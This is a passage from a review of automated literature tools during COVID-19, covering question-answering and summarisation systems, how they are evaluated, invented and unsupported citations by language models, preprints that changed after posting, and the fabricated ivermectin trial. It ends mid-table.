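It also doesn't show how much the errors matter. A wrong publication year usually changes nothing, but swapping the treatment and control groups reverses a study's result. Confusing a standard error with a standard deviation can be just as harmful. If a study of 100 patients reports an average with a standard error of 2, and a program records the 2 as a standard deviation, the pooling software divides it by the square root of 100 and gets a standard error of 0.2. Pooling typically weights each study by 1 divided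 by the square of its standard error, so the study gets 100 times the weight it should have and may dominate the result.

The newest systems can make such errors easier or harder to find, depending on their design. ReviewPilot logs its sources, so a reviewer can check the important cells first, much as the Kaggle judges could. AutoSynthesis passes its extracted results straight to a meta-analysis, so an error can reach the final report unless someone checks the results against the papers.

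People also make mistakes that simple software could catch. Smith and colleagues' table of early baricitinib studies lists 25 patients who died or needed a ventilator in a control group of 20. A program that compares each count with the size of its group would flag that row. It would not detect two swapped groups if both numbers were plausible.

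## Answering questions and summarising findings

Some systems built in 2020 answered a typed question with a sentence or a paragraph. This is closer to what a busy doctor wants than a table of extracted results, which leaves the reader to work out the answer. The systems' developers could test fairly well whether an answer was on the right subject, but found it much harder to test whether it was correct.

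### From a question to a summary

CAiRE-COVID, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, won one of the tasks in the first round of the Kaggle contest. Su, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *CAiRE-COVID*, show how it handled the question "What are the risk factors for COVID-19?":

1. Keyword ranking searched the full text of CORD-19 paragraph by paragraph and returned the best matches.
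2. Two question-answering models read each paragraph and marked the words most likely to be the answer, called the answer span. One model had learned from six general sets of questions, and the other was a version of BioBERT. If they chose the same words, or one choice contained the other, the system merged the two. Otherwise it kept both. It displayed the whole sentence around each span.
3. The system reordered the paragraphs, using the number of query words in each and the models' confidence in their answers.
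4. It produced two summaries, one extractive and one abstractive.

CAiRE-COVID produced an extractive summary, which copies sentences from the papers, by choosing the three answer sentences that most resembled the question. It also produced an abstractive summary, which consists of newly written sentences, using the language model BART. For each of the top paragraphs, BART wrote a short summary from the paragraph, its answer spans and the question. The system then joined these summaries end to end.

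One retrieved paper reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had suggested epilepsy as a possible risk factor, "despite the lack of evidence". The extractive summary included the whole sentence. The abstractive summary left out the quoted phrase, so epilepsy looked like any other risk factor. It also described the prevalence of diabetes patients in intensive care as "two- to threefold higher", without giving a comparison.

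Copying sentences also caused problems. The third sentence of the extractive summary was itself a question, about which factors influence a person's susceptibility to the disease. The program selected sentences by their resemblance to the user's question, and another question on the same subject resembles it closely.

Neither summary compared the papers with one another. If two paragraphs had reported opposite results, BART would have summarised each separately, giving the reader two contradictory statements in a row. This lack of comparison was common in 2020. Chen and colleagues note that text-mining software typically identified the claims in single articles, and that later programs or the reader had to combine them and decide which were accurate and current.

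CO-Search, from the software company Salesforce, used similar components for a different purpose. Esteva, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *CO-Search*, describe a system that extracted answers and wrote a short summary of the retrieved papers, then used both to reorder the papers:

final score = retrieval score × 1.1ᴺ × (½ + ½ × similarity)

N is the number of extracted answers that appear in the paper. Similarity measures how closely the paper's best-matching paragraph resembles the summary, up to a maximum of 1. A paper with three of the answers and a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.20 times its retrieval score (1.33 × 0.9). A paper with none of the answers and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.70 times its score.

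A mistake in the summary could therefore move a good paper down the list, but the reader could still find it. The formula also rewards papers that agree with the other retrieved papers, so a single sound study that contradicts many poor ones would probably rank lower. The model based the summary on only the first few sentences of the retrieved paragraphs, up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

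Su and colleagues tested their question-answering models on 124 pairs of questions and COVID-19 articles. The sentence ranked first contained the answer for 19% of the full-sentence questions, and the top three sentences included 48% of the answers. Nobody had yet compiled a set of COVID-19 questions with model summaries, so they tested the summariser on general collections of documents and debate topics. Esteva and colleagues evaluated CO-Search on the rankings from TREC-COVID, where it would have come 21st among all submissions in the first round and in the top three in the second. Neither team measured how often a summary of COVID-19 research was correct.

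### Counting facts and checking claims

EPIC-QA, a contest held in 2020, tested answers more directly. Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic question answering for multiple stakeholders, the epidemic question answering dataset*, describe how professional indexers from the National Library of Medicine wrote an answer key for each question. The key was a list of separate facts, which the organisers called nuggets. The indexers then marked which sentences in the retrieved passages contained which facts. Systems submitted a ranked list of passages, and each passage earned a novelty score:

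novelty score = a × (a + 1) / (a + s)

Here a is the number of facts that no earlier passage on the list supplied, and s is the number of sentences in the passage. Two new facts in one sentence score 2 × 3 / 3 = 2 points. The same two facts spread over four sentences score 1 point, and a passage that only repeats earlier facts scores 0. The organisers then combined the passage scores the way NDCG combines relevance grades.

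This is a better measure of a useful answer than TREC-COVID's relevance grades, because a system can't score well by returning ten passages that all make the same point. The best run on the experts' questions scored 0.371 out of 1, and the best on the general public's questions, from a different team, scored 0.368.

For this measure, Goodwin and colleagues counted any statement that answered the question, accurate or not, because they wanted to map everything the documents asserted. The relevance of the statements was also sometimes doubtful. For a question about which vaccine trials had paused and why, the indexers credited a sentence about a pause in testing hydroxychloroquine, which is not a vaccine, with six facts, including "trial pause" and "patient safety". The sentence would have earned 6 points if none of those facts had appeared earlier.

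SciFact took a claim instead of a question and looked for abstracts that supported or refuted it. To build a test, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, had annotators write 1,409 claims based on sentences in which one paper cites another. An expert reversed some to create false claims. The program retrieved the three abstracts whose words best matched a claim, picked out the sentences that seemed relevant, and labelled each abstract. Its F1 score for finding an abstract, labelling it correctly and choosing the right sentences was 0.47, rising to 0.73 when the researchers supplied the correct abstracts, so much of the difficulty was in the search.

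Many of the remaining errors involved the direction of an effect. For example, the program might find that suppressing an enzyme increased fat production, but fail to identify this as evidence against a claim that blocking the enzyme impaired fat production. Other errors came from misreading statistics or failing to recognise *Drosophila* as a fruit fly.

In the COVID-19 trial of SciFact, a medical student wrote 36 claims, judged the program's results on them, and found the results plausible for 23 (64%). Results counted as plausible if the program had found some evidence and at least half of the abstracts had reasonable labels and sentences, so a plausible result could still include several errors. With one judge and 36 claims, the figure is only a rough indication.

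The program found one abstract supporting the claim that the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir had produced favourable responses in coronavirus patients, and another reporting that the treatment had failed. Wadden and colleagues deliberately designed it not to give an overall verdict, because deciding whether a scientific claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

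*Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (2020) describes a later system that checked the same 36 claims against 192,459 abstracts from CORD-19. The system also judged 142 other claims, many of them popular myths, and treated a claim as refuted if it found no evidence. This rule worked in the system's favour because 101 of the 142 claims were false, so a program that never found any evidence would have been right 71% of the time. The rule suits a rumour that Bill Gates caused the pandemic, but it would be dangerous for new findings, because many true statements about a disease have no published evidence in the first weeks of an epidemic.

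### What word overlap misses

Developers who train a summariser need to score thousands of summaries, and paying experts to read them all would be too expensive. Most have used ROUGE, which measures how many words a generated summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Developers usually report both as F1 scores.

Suppose that the human summary is "The drug did not reduce deaths among patients in intensive care". Two programs produce the following sentences:

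| Generated sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce deaths among patients in intensive care | No | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Treatment made no difference to mortality in critically ill people | Yes | 0.10 | 0 |

The first sentence shares ten of the eleven words in the human summary but reverses its meaning. The second has the right meaning but shares only the word "in". ROUGE gives "not" the same weight as "the", so it can't detect a reversed finding.

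In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained five versions of BART to generate the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the titles and abstracts of the trials they included. A doctor rated each version's summaries for 100 reviews. Depending on the version, 88 to 97 of the 100 summaries were fluent, but only 34 to 54 agreed reasonably well with the findings of the Cochrane review.

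The ROUGE scores hardly differed, ranging from 0.263 to 0.268 on the set of reviews that the doctor's sample came from. On a second set, the version the doctor had found least factual scored highest. Across all the rated summaries, higher ROUGE scores went with slightly better factual accuracy, but the link was so weak that it could have been due to chance.

Wallace and colleagues tried an alternative, a program that classified each summary by whether it reported a significant effect and compared the results. Its scores correlated with the doctor's ratings but explained only about 5% of their variation, which was too little to identify the best of the five versions.

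Later work confirmed that overlap scores such as ROUGE can favour the wrong system. Otmakhova and colleagues, in *The patient is more dead than alive* (2022), proposed that people judge separate aspects of a summary, such as whether it names the right patients, treatment and outcome, which direction of effect it reports, and how strongly it states the claim. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, applied this approach to six systems from a 2022 contest. When people compared the summaries directly, they preferred the system ranked fifth by ROUGE, and the system ranked second by ROUGE came last.

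Six systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and only one of the five people who made the direct comparisons had biomedical training. Checking whether two summaries named the same patients, treatments and outcomes may be a better automatic measure, since in this study it produced rankings much closer to the human ones.

### Summaries that combine several studies

Unlike summarising one paper, summarising a group of trials requires deciding what they show together when their results conflict, which is most of a reviewer's work. For *MS2*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) assembled 20,000 reviews and the 470,000 studies they summarised, partly in response to the pandemic. By their automatic labelling, the direction of effect in a single study matched that of its review only 54% of the time, so a program that simply repeated one study would often be wrong.

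They trained BART on this collection and compared its summaries with the published reviews. In 67 of 133 cases, or 50%, the summary reported the same direction of effect as the review. The full results show where it went wrong:

| Conclusion of the published review | Number of reviews | Summary agreed | Summary reported a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 82 | 56 | 56 |
| No effect | 5 | 1 | 3 |
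| Negative effect | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Insufficient evidence | 39 | 5 | 19 |

Complete reversals were rare, and the program reported a positive effect where the reviewers had found a negative one in only one case. The most common serious error was reporting a positive effect where the reviewers had judged the evidence insufficient, which happened in 19 of 39 such cases. A program that always reported a positive effect would have agreed with 82 of the 133 reviews, or 62%, which is more than BART did. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that using such a system in practice would be premature.

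Some of the content did not come from the studies. Wang and colleagues found seven-word phrases that recurred in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also occurred in the summaries used for training, and almost none occurred in the papers being summarised. Many of the phrases were harmless, but some contained a conclusion, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that repeats this phrase will sometimes be right, because many Cochrane reviews end that way, but the reader learns nothing from it about the trials in question.

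The systems also had little means of judging study quality. BART could read at most 1,024 tokens, while the average Cochrane review in the study by Wallace and colleagues covered ten trials with abstracts of 245 words each, so most of the text did not fit. By default, the researchers filled the space with titles and with sentences from the beginnings and ends of abstracts, regardless of the trial's quality. In one version they used RobotReviewer to put large trials with a low risk of bias first, and the number of factually sound summaries rose from 34 to 46 in 100. Marking the sentences that stated each trial's patients, treatments and main findings alone raised it to 54, but doing both gave only 47.

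*Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad and Marshall, 2023) describes a public prototype that also ranked trials by size and estimated quality before summarising them. Its summaries were fluent and relevant, but it too added statements that the trials did not support. Its developers considered it unsuitable for medical use.

Larger language models improved on part of this. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people with medical training to assess summaries by GPT-3, which had received no examples of the task. It mostly summarised single trials accurately but had trouble combining the findings of several. Smaller models still made mistakes on single trials. *FactPICO* (2024) includes Alpaca's summary of a trial that compared riociguat, a lung drug, with a placebo. The summary described a comparison but never mentioned the placebo, so a reader could not tell what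 the drug had been compared with.

### Invented references and unsupported ones

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works, which could write literature summaries with citations. Users quickly got it to produce convincing articles full of false statements and invented references. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Galactica generated references the same way as any other text, by predicting likely words rather than looking anything up, so the author, title and journal it gave might not belong to a real paper.

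Later models invented fewer references. Walters and Wilder, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Progress was slower after that. Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for reviews on three mental disorders and found that 20% of 176 references did not exist. The rate was 6% for depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. A model relying only on its training data would probably do even worse on a new disease, because that data would include few or no papers about it.

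Searching the literature before answering prevents most invented references. OpenScholar retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer from them, much as CAiRE-COVID did with CORD-19. Asai and colleagues found in *OpenScholar* (2024) that GPT-4o without search invented 78–90% of its references when asked about recent research. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time when a small model wrote them and 70% of the time when GPT-4o did. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without search 32% of the time.

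These are strong results, but experts can prefer an answer without checking every statement in it. They preferred OpenScholar's answers largely because those answers covered more material. A longer answer may well be more useful, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong.

Models also sometimes cite real papers that do not support their statements. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) checked models' answers to medical questions against the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. A language model did the checking, but it agreed with doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with one another.

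Deep-research tools, which search repeatedly for several minutes and then write a long report, have similar faults. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of these tools and AI search engines, found that 40–80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) assessed reports against over 2,500 criteria written by experts. Google's and OpenAI's deep-research agents met fewer than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed unstated parts of the request or reasoned poorly about what they had found. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those tested, so these faults may now be less common.

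### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), studied summaries that make broader claims than the research supports, an error that correct citations do not prevent. For example, a paper may report that a treatment reduced symptoms among the patients in one trial. Writing that the treatment "reduces symptoms" presents a past result in a particular group as a general fact, and recommending the treatment goes further still.

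In a study of 4,900 summaries from ten models, researchers looked for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human experts' summaries of the same medical papers. If the human rate had been 10%, for example, the models' rate would have been about 35%. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

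Some of these generalisations are probably harmless. Scientists often use the present tense themselves, and a specialist who reads that a drug "reduces symptoms" will know to ask in whom, but a patient or an official may not. The mistake also resembles those in MS2, where the program turned insufficient evidence into a positive effect, and CAiRE-COVID, which dropped the words "despite the lack of evidence". All three systems removed the qualifications that tell a reader how far to trust a finding.

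Between 2020 and 2025, summaries of single papers became more accurate, and the amount of text models could read at once grew from 1,024 tokens to many full papers. Invented references became much less common in tools that search before they write, but unsupported citations and exaggerated conclusions were still frequent in the 2025 tests.

### The cost of checking a summary

A ranked list of papers is quick to check. The TREC-COVID assessors needed a little over a minute to decide whether a paper was relevant, and a doctor who opens an irrelevant paper can go on to the next. The search engine doesn't generate any claims about what the papers found.

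A summary's style gives no hint of which claims are wrong. Nearly all the summaries in the study by Wallace and colleagues were fluent, including the many that misrepresented the evidence. Even people with medical training could be poor judges. The researchers tried out three and rejected two for giving uniformly high scores, even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the corresponding Cochrane review. The third was more reliable, but when one of the researchers, also a doctor, rated a further sample, his scores for factual accuracy averaged 1.6 points higher than the third rater's on a five-point scale. They often disagreed when a review found little reliable evidence but hinted at a benefit, because it was unclear how much to penalise a summary that left out the hint.

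The ratings cost only about $3 per summary because the doctor could compare each summary with a finished Cochrane review. Someone who asks a new question has no such review. To check the answer properly, that person would have to read the trials, ten on average in this collection, and decide what they show together. This would take up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

Citations make checking faster if they lead to a specific passage. A reader who followed a link from CAiRE-COVID's sentence about epilepsy would have seen the missing words at once. One version of Ramprasad and Marshall's prototype let users trace individual words of a summary back to the trials they came from. With links like these, a reader can check only the two or three statements that matter most for a decision, and can spot invented references immediately.

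A reader can follow links only to the studies a summary cites. If the search missed the largest trial, or the model left it out, the conclusion may be wrong even if every citation is accurate. Finding the omission requires a second search. A link also does not show whether the cited study was well designed or whether its conclusions still stand, since the paper may have changed since the tool read it or a journal may have retracted it.

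## Preprints that changed after posting

Researchers can post a new version of their preprint at any time, and a journal may later publish the study with different figures or a different conclusion. A review or summary based on the first version is then out of date, even if it was accurate when written.

### Including or leaving out preprints

Projects in 2020 handled preprints differently. Shemilt and colleagues note that the UK living map left them out. CORD-19 and TREC-COVID included them, often as separate entries from the journal versions. COVID-NMA, a living review of COVID-19 treatments run with Cochrane, also included them, but its team watched for later versions.

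Leaving out preprints meant ignoring about half of the studies on treatment and prevention. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, used COVID-NMA's database to find 556 such studies that had appeared by mid-August 2020. Of these, 272 (49%) existed only as preprints. The 66 preprints that had reached a journal took a median of 76 days to be published. The typical wait was probably longer, because this figure leaves out the 272 still unpublished. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, found a median of 186 days for trials posted in 2021.

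A review limited to journal articles would have picked up some important results late. The dexamethasone trial appeared on medRxiv on 22 June 2020 and in a journal 25 days later, on 17 July. Medical Xpress reported in *COVID-19 preprint data rapidly influenced critical care practice* (2020) that Australian intensive care units adopted steroids almost immediately after the preprint and changed their practice little when the article came out. Peter Horby, who co-led the trial, argues in *Why preprints are good for patients* (2022) that rapid release of trial results probably saved lives and should become the norm. Andrew Udy, who helped study the Australian response, is more cautious. He points out that this was a high-quality trial of a familiar drug, and he hopes doctors would not adopt a riskier treatment so quickly.

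*Rise of the preprint* (Watson, 2022) gives examples of both benefit and harm from preprints. One preprint, which appeared in a journal a month later, showed that infectiousness peaked before symptoms began. According to Gabriel Leung, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, its data led many countries to change their quarantine and contact-tracing policies. Another preprint suggested that the new virus had "uncanny" similarities to HIV. It was gone from bioRxiv within 48 hours, but the conspiracy theories it had started continued.

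### How often the evidence changed

Several teams have measured how much preprints changed. Oikonomidi and colleagues found 139 studies with more than one version, either a preprint and a journal article or several versions of the preprint. They used software to highlight the differences and read the highlighted text. The results or the abstract's conclusion changed in 63 studies (45%). The conclusion changed in 33 (24%). In 29 (21%), an effect estimate changed by at least 10% or a result gained or lost statistical significance.

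*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the published articles. Four people graded the changes in meaning. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others, but only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint. The COVID-19 papers reached journals unusually quickly, after a median of 19 days. All of them had been published by the end of April 2020, when only 4% of COVID-19 preprints had appeared in a journal.

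Bai and colleagues followed 152 preprints of randomised trials posted in 2021. Journals had published 119 of them by October 2022. Two reviewers read both versions of each in full and found differences in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 65 (55%), but the main conclusion changed in only two. In one, a treatment that had seemed ineffective appeared beneficial after the authors changed their statistical method. In the other, the authors found errors in their analysis, withdrew the preprint, which had reported a benefit, and published a negative result.

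*Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most reassuring figures. It covers five outcomes, including deaths and serious adverse events, in 109 drug trials from COVID-NMA. In 81 trials, the preprint and journal article matched on every outcome. Nine had slightly different effect estimates, and the rest had only added or dropped an outcome. The direction of an effect changed in one trial, but no result gained or lost statistical significance and no conclusion changed.

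| Comparison | What the researchers compared | Any change | Changed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of treatment and prevention, to August 2020 | 45% | 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | Abstracts of COVID-19 papers published by April 2020 | 76% | 17% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 trials first posted in 2021 | 55% | 2% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 drug trials, to July 2022 | 26% | 0% |

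### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 24% and 2% comes from how the two studies defined a changed conclusion. Oikonomidi and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed if the authors added or removed a statement of uncertainty. This was the most common kind of change they found, and in 12 of 40 cases a positive conclusion stayed positive but became more cautious. Bai and colleagues counted only a switch between benefit and no benefit, so they would not have counted any of these 12. Their definition suits someone who wants to know whether a drug works, but the broader one matters more for summaries because a reader needs to know how certain a finding is.

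The definitions of "any change" differ too. Bai and colleagues counted additions, such as a new subgroup analysis, as changes. Results for the main outcome changed in 28% of the trials they examined. The closest figure from Oikonomidi and colleagues is for a change in any result, which they found in 38% of the 66 preprints that had journal articles.

The period also mattered, because some early preprints reported unfinished studies. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that the sample size had also changed in a third of the cases where results differed between versions. Among the 2021 trials, the sample size changed in only seven of 119. Davidson and colleagues excluded 13 trials because the preprint gave interim results and the article gave final ones. Counting these as changed would have raised their figure from 26% to 34% (41 of 122).

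Study type is a less convincing explanation, although trials might be expected to change less than observational studies because researchers normally fix a trial's outcomes and analysis in advance. Oikonomidi and colleagues looked separately at 25 trials and stronger observational studies suitable for COVID-NMA's statistical analyses. Of these, 60% had changed in some way and 32% had a different conclusion. The group is too small to show that better studies changed more, but it gives no sign that they were more stable in 2020.

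Most changes to trial results were small. Among the changed odds ratios that Bai and colleagues could compare, the article's figure was typically 1.01 times the preprint's, a difference that would barely affect a meta-analysis. Observational estimates could change much more. In *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022) describe a study of patients in New York. Its odds ratio for hospital admission among those over 75 fell from 66.8 in the preprint, which covered 4,103 people, to 37.9 in the article, which covered 5,279. Both versions show that age was a major risk, but a model using the preprint's figure would have started with an odds ratio 76% higher than the article's.

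A reader could therefore be fairly confident in the main conclusion of a completed trial posted in 2021 if a journal later published it. A preprint from March 2020 was much more likely to be an early report on incomplete data.

### Unpublished preprints and shared errors

That proviso matters because a comparison with journal articles leaves out preprints that no journal published, such as the ivermectin trial withdrawn in 2021. Bai and colleagues followed 152 trials, of which 33 were still unpublished after at least nine months. Trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk, so the unpublished ones were probably weaker on average. In the extreme case that all 33 had unsound conclusions, the share of preprints with a wrong or changed conclusion would be 35 of 152, or 23%, rather than 2%. But Davidson and colleagues found that published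 and unpublished trials had generally similar characteristics, so it is unclear how much weaker the unpublished ones were.

Miura and Sakata (2026) report in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* that about 79% of preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv eventually reach a journal. They also found that, in long-established journals, mainly in biology, a growing share of citations to preprints went to ones that no journal had published within two years.

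The comparisons also treat the journal article as the correct version, so if both versions contain the same mistake or the same invented data, they count as consistent. Peer review may not improve even the basic reporting of a trial. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress found no major improvement in reporting between the preprints and journal articles of 78 COVID-19 trials. Only 14% of the trial reports in the wider sample described harms adequately.

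A language model could help by rating preprints that no journal has reviewed. In *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews* (2025), GPT-4o rated published articles higher on average than unpublished preprints for significance (6.95 versus 6.01), with similar gaps for originality and interest to readers. A difference between averages does not show that the model can identify a particular bad preprint, and an original and interesting paper can still be wrong.

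The evidence supports including preprints and assessing each one. Bai and colleagues recommend this, and advise updating a review when a journal publishes a preprint it included. Reviewers can also pool the results with and without preprints to see whether the answer depends on them. Excluding preprints is easier to defend for a project like the living map, which listed studies without pooling them and already struggled with the number of records. But its users needed to know that it was missing the newest research.

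### Summaries of an outdated version

Automation adds another problem, because a summary or table made from version 1 of a preprint does not change when version 2 appears. Oikonomidi and colleagues give the example of ELACOI, a randomised trial of antiviral drugs. The first version of the preprint reported on 44 patients, and 24% of those taking lopinavir/ritonavir had adverse events. The authors did not mention that these results were preliminary. Three weeks later, the final version reported on 86 patients, and the figure was 35%.

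A program that copied 24% into a table in the first week would have extracted it correctly, and the figure would still match the cited version if someone checked it later. The usual accuracy tests for data extraction can't detect a figure that has since changed, because they compare it with the document it came from, not with the latest account of the study.

People also cite outdated versions of preprints. Gehanno and colleagues checked COVID-19 research articles published in four leading medical journals during the first 11 months of 2020. The articles cited 182 medRxiv preprints, 51 of which had already appeared in a journal when the citing article came out. For 21 of those 51, the journal version had different data or a different conclusion.

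To catch such changes, a system has to store more than the extracted value. It needs the document's identifier and version number, the date it read the document, the passage the value came from, and the document's status (preprint, journal article, corrected or withdrawn). It can then do the following at regular intervals:

1. Ask the preprint server whether there is a newer version, a journal article or a withdrawal notice.
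2. Search separately for a journal article, in case the server has not linked to it.
3. Extract the same values from the new version and compare them with the old ones.
4. Recalculate any pooled result that used the old values, and alert the people who received it.

Programs can request each preprint's version number, date and journal DOI through bioRxiv's public interface. But Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr (2025), in *PreprintToPaper dataset*, found that the interface returned the same abstract for every version of a preprint. A program that compared those abstracts would detect no changes, so it has to compare the full texts instead.

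Counting altered words is not a reliable way to tell whether an abstract's meaning has changed. Brierley and colleagues found that some abstracts with major changes in meaning had very few changes in wording, while others were heavily rearranged without any change in meaning. A current language model could probably identify changes in meaning more reliably than a word count, but a reviewer would still need to check any change that affects a decision.

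### Finding the later version

Preprint servers often fail to link a preprint to its journal article. Of the 61 medRxiv preprints that Oikonomidi and colleagues matched to articles, the server showed the link for only 26. medRxiv's records still have gaps. Its own data showed that 53% of preprints had been published in journals, but Miura and Sakata found that the share was 79% after they searched for missing links. A system that relies on the server's status field will therefore label many published studies as unpublished.

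Searching for the exact title does not solve this, because authors often change it. Among the 51 outdated citations that Gehanno and colleagues found, 23 were to preprints whose journal versions had a different title. Miura and Sakata instead required the same first author and a sufficient overlap between the titles, measured by the Dice similarity:

similarity = 2 × words in common / (words in first title + words in second title)

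The New York study's preprint title has 17 words and its article title has 22, and the two give different numbers of patients. They share 13 words, so their similarity is 2 × 13 / (17 + 22), or 0.67. This is well above the 0.3 threshold Miura and Sakata used. An exact search would have missed the match. A lower threshold finds more true pairs but also links more unrelated papers by the same author.

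Matching can work well when it uses more information. The program developed for Oikonomidi and colleagues' study also compared author lists and dates, and found all but two of the 740 links that medRxiv already listed. The links that medRxiv had missed may have been harder to find, but the team also contacted authors for all 272 unpublished preprints, and the 123 replies revealed no further links.

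COVID-NMA used such a tool. According to Davidson and colleagues, it automatically alerted the reviewers when a preprint changed or a journal published it. Monitoring preprints by hand would have been nearly impossible. After an alert, two researchers independently extracted the new data and settled any disagreements.

Badalova and colleagues report that Rxivist, a database of bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints, stored only one version of each. Europe PMC, a large index of biomedical papers, records withdrawals and keeps every version of preprints from many servers, but not from bioRxiv or medRxiv. A tool that relies on either service would need another source for the version history of most biomedical preprints.

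It is less clear how AI research assistants handle versions. An assistant that runs a new search for every question can find the latest version if its index is up to date, but a report saved last month won't change. A model that answers from its training data may have learned from several versions of a study without any record of which figure came from which version. One simple test is to ask an assistant what percentage of patients in ELACOI had adverse events on lopinavir/ritonavir, and see whether it answers 24% or 35% and names the version it used.

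## Retracted and fabricated studies

Checking for a newer version of a paper does not help if the paper's data were false from the start. The best-documented example from the pandemic is a trial of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms. Several meta-analyses included the trial before a student looked at its patient records.

### The ivermectin trial

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five co-authors posted a preprint on Research Square describing a study of 600 people in six groups of 100. Four groups were COVID-19 patients, half of whom took ivermectin, and the team reported far fewer deaths among those who did. It was the largest trial of the drug at the time, and about 30 other papers cited it, according to Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, by the medical student Jack Lawrence.

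One of those papers was a meta-analysis led by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool. *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (Sax, 2022) is an account of it by the editor of the journal that published it. When Hill first presented the results, around January 2021, they showed 83% fewer deaths with ivermectin. The researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. By the time the paper appeared, on 6 July 2021, further studies had lowered that figure to 56%. The paper covered 24 trials with 3,328 patients, according to Chemistry World.

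Elgazzar's preprint linked to its data, but the file required a $9 subscription and a password, which Lawrence correctly guessed was 1234. He asked Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in numerical data, to examine the file. In *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, Brown (2021) found that about 60 of the 100 records for severely ill patients who did not take ivermectin were copies of 32 others, down to the misspelling "coguh". The comparison group for milder cases had another 19 copies. Some copies differed from the original by a letter or a digit, which is hard to explain as accidental pasting.

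By Grftr News's count, duplicated patients made up about half of the deaths recorded in the file. The file also contradicted the preprint. The preprint reported four deaths among the milder cases who did not take ivermectin, but the file had none. It reported two deaths among severely ill patients on the drug, but the file had four.

Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, eight months after it appeared and eight days after Hill's paper. Its statement, which Cruciani quotes in *Correction*, cited "evidence of both plagiarism and anomalies in the dataset". The authors had not answered Lawrence's questions. In August, Hill's journal warned readers about his meta-analysis, and Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reports that his team agreed to retract it. Their replacement paper, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani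 and Pilkington, 2022), groups the trials by quality.

| Analysis | Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Hill's first presentation, about January 2021 | 0.17 (0.08–0.35) |
| Hill's published paper, July 2021 | 0.44 |
| Elgazzar's trial alone | 0.08 (0.02–0.35) |
| Trials at low risk of bias, January 2022 | 0.96 (0.56–1.66) |

Later trials are consistent with the last row. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of 40 trials, gives a ratio of 0.93 (0.74–1.18) after excluding trials at high risk of bias.

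The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz recalculated two other meta-analyses for Lawrence's article, leaving out Elgazzar's trial. The benefit shrank, but it disappeared only when he also removed a second poor-quality study. A reviewer who dropped only the withdrawn preprint might still have concluded that ivermectin worked.

### How one trial can shift a pooled result

Meta-analysts usually pool ratios on a logarithmic scale and weight each one by its precision, a method called inverse-variance weighting:

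pooled log ratio = Σ (yᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ (1 / sᵢ²)

Here yᵢ is the natural logarithm of a study's ratio and sᵢ is its standard error. The standard error can be recovered from a 95% confidence interval by subtracting the logarithm of the lower limit from that of the upper limit and dividing by 3.92. The published intervals for Elgazzar's trial and for the low-risk trials, treated here as a single study, give the following:

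| | Ratio | Log ratio | Standard error | Weight (1/s²) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
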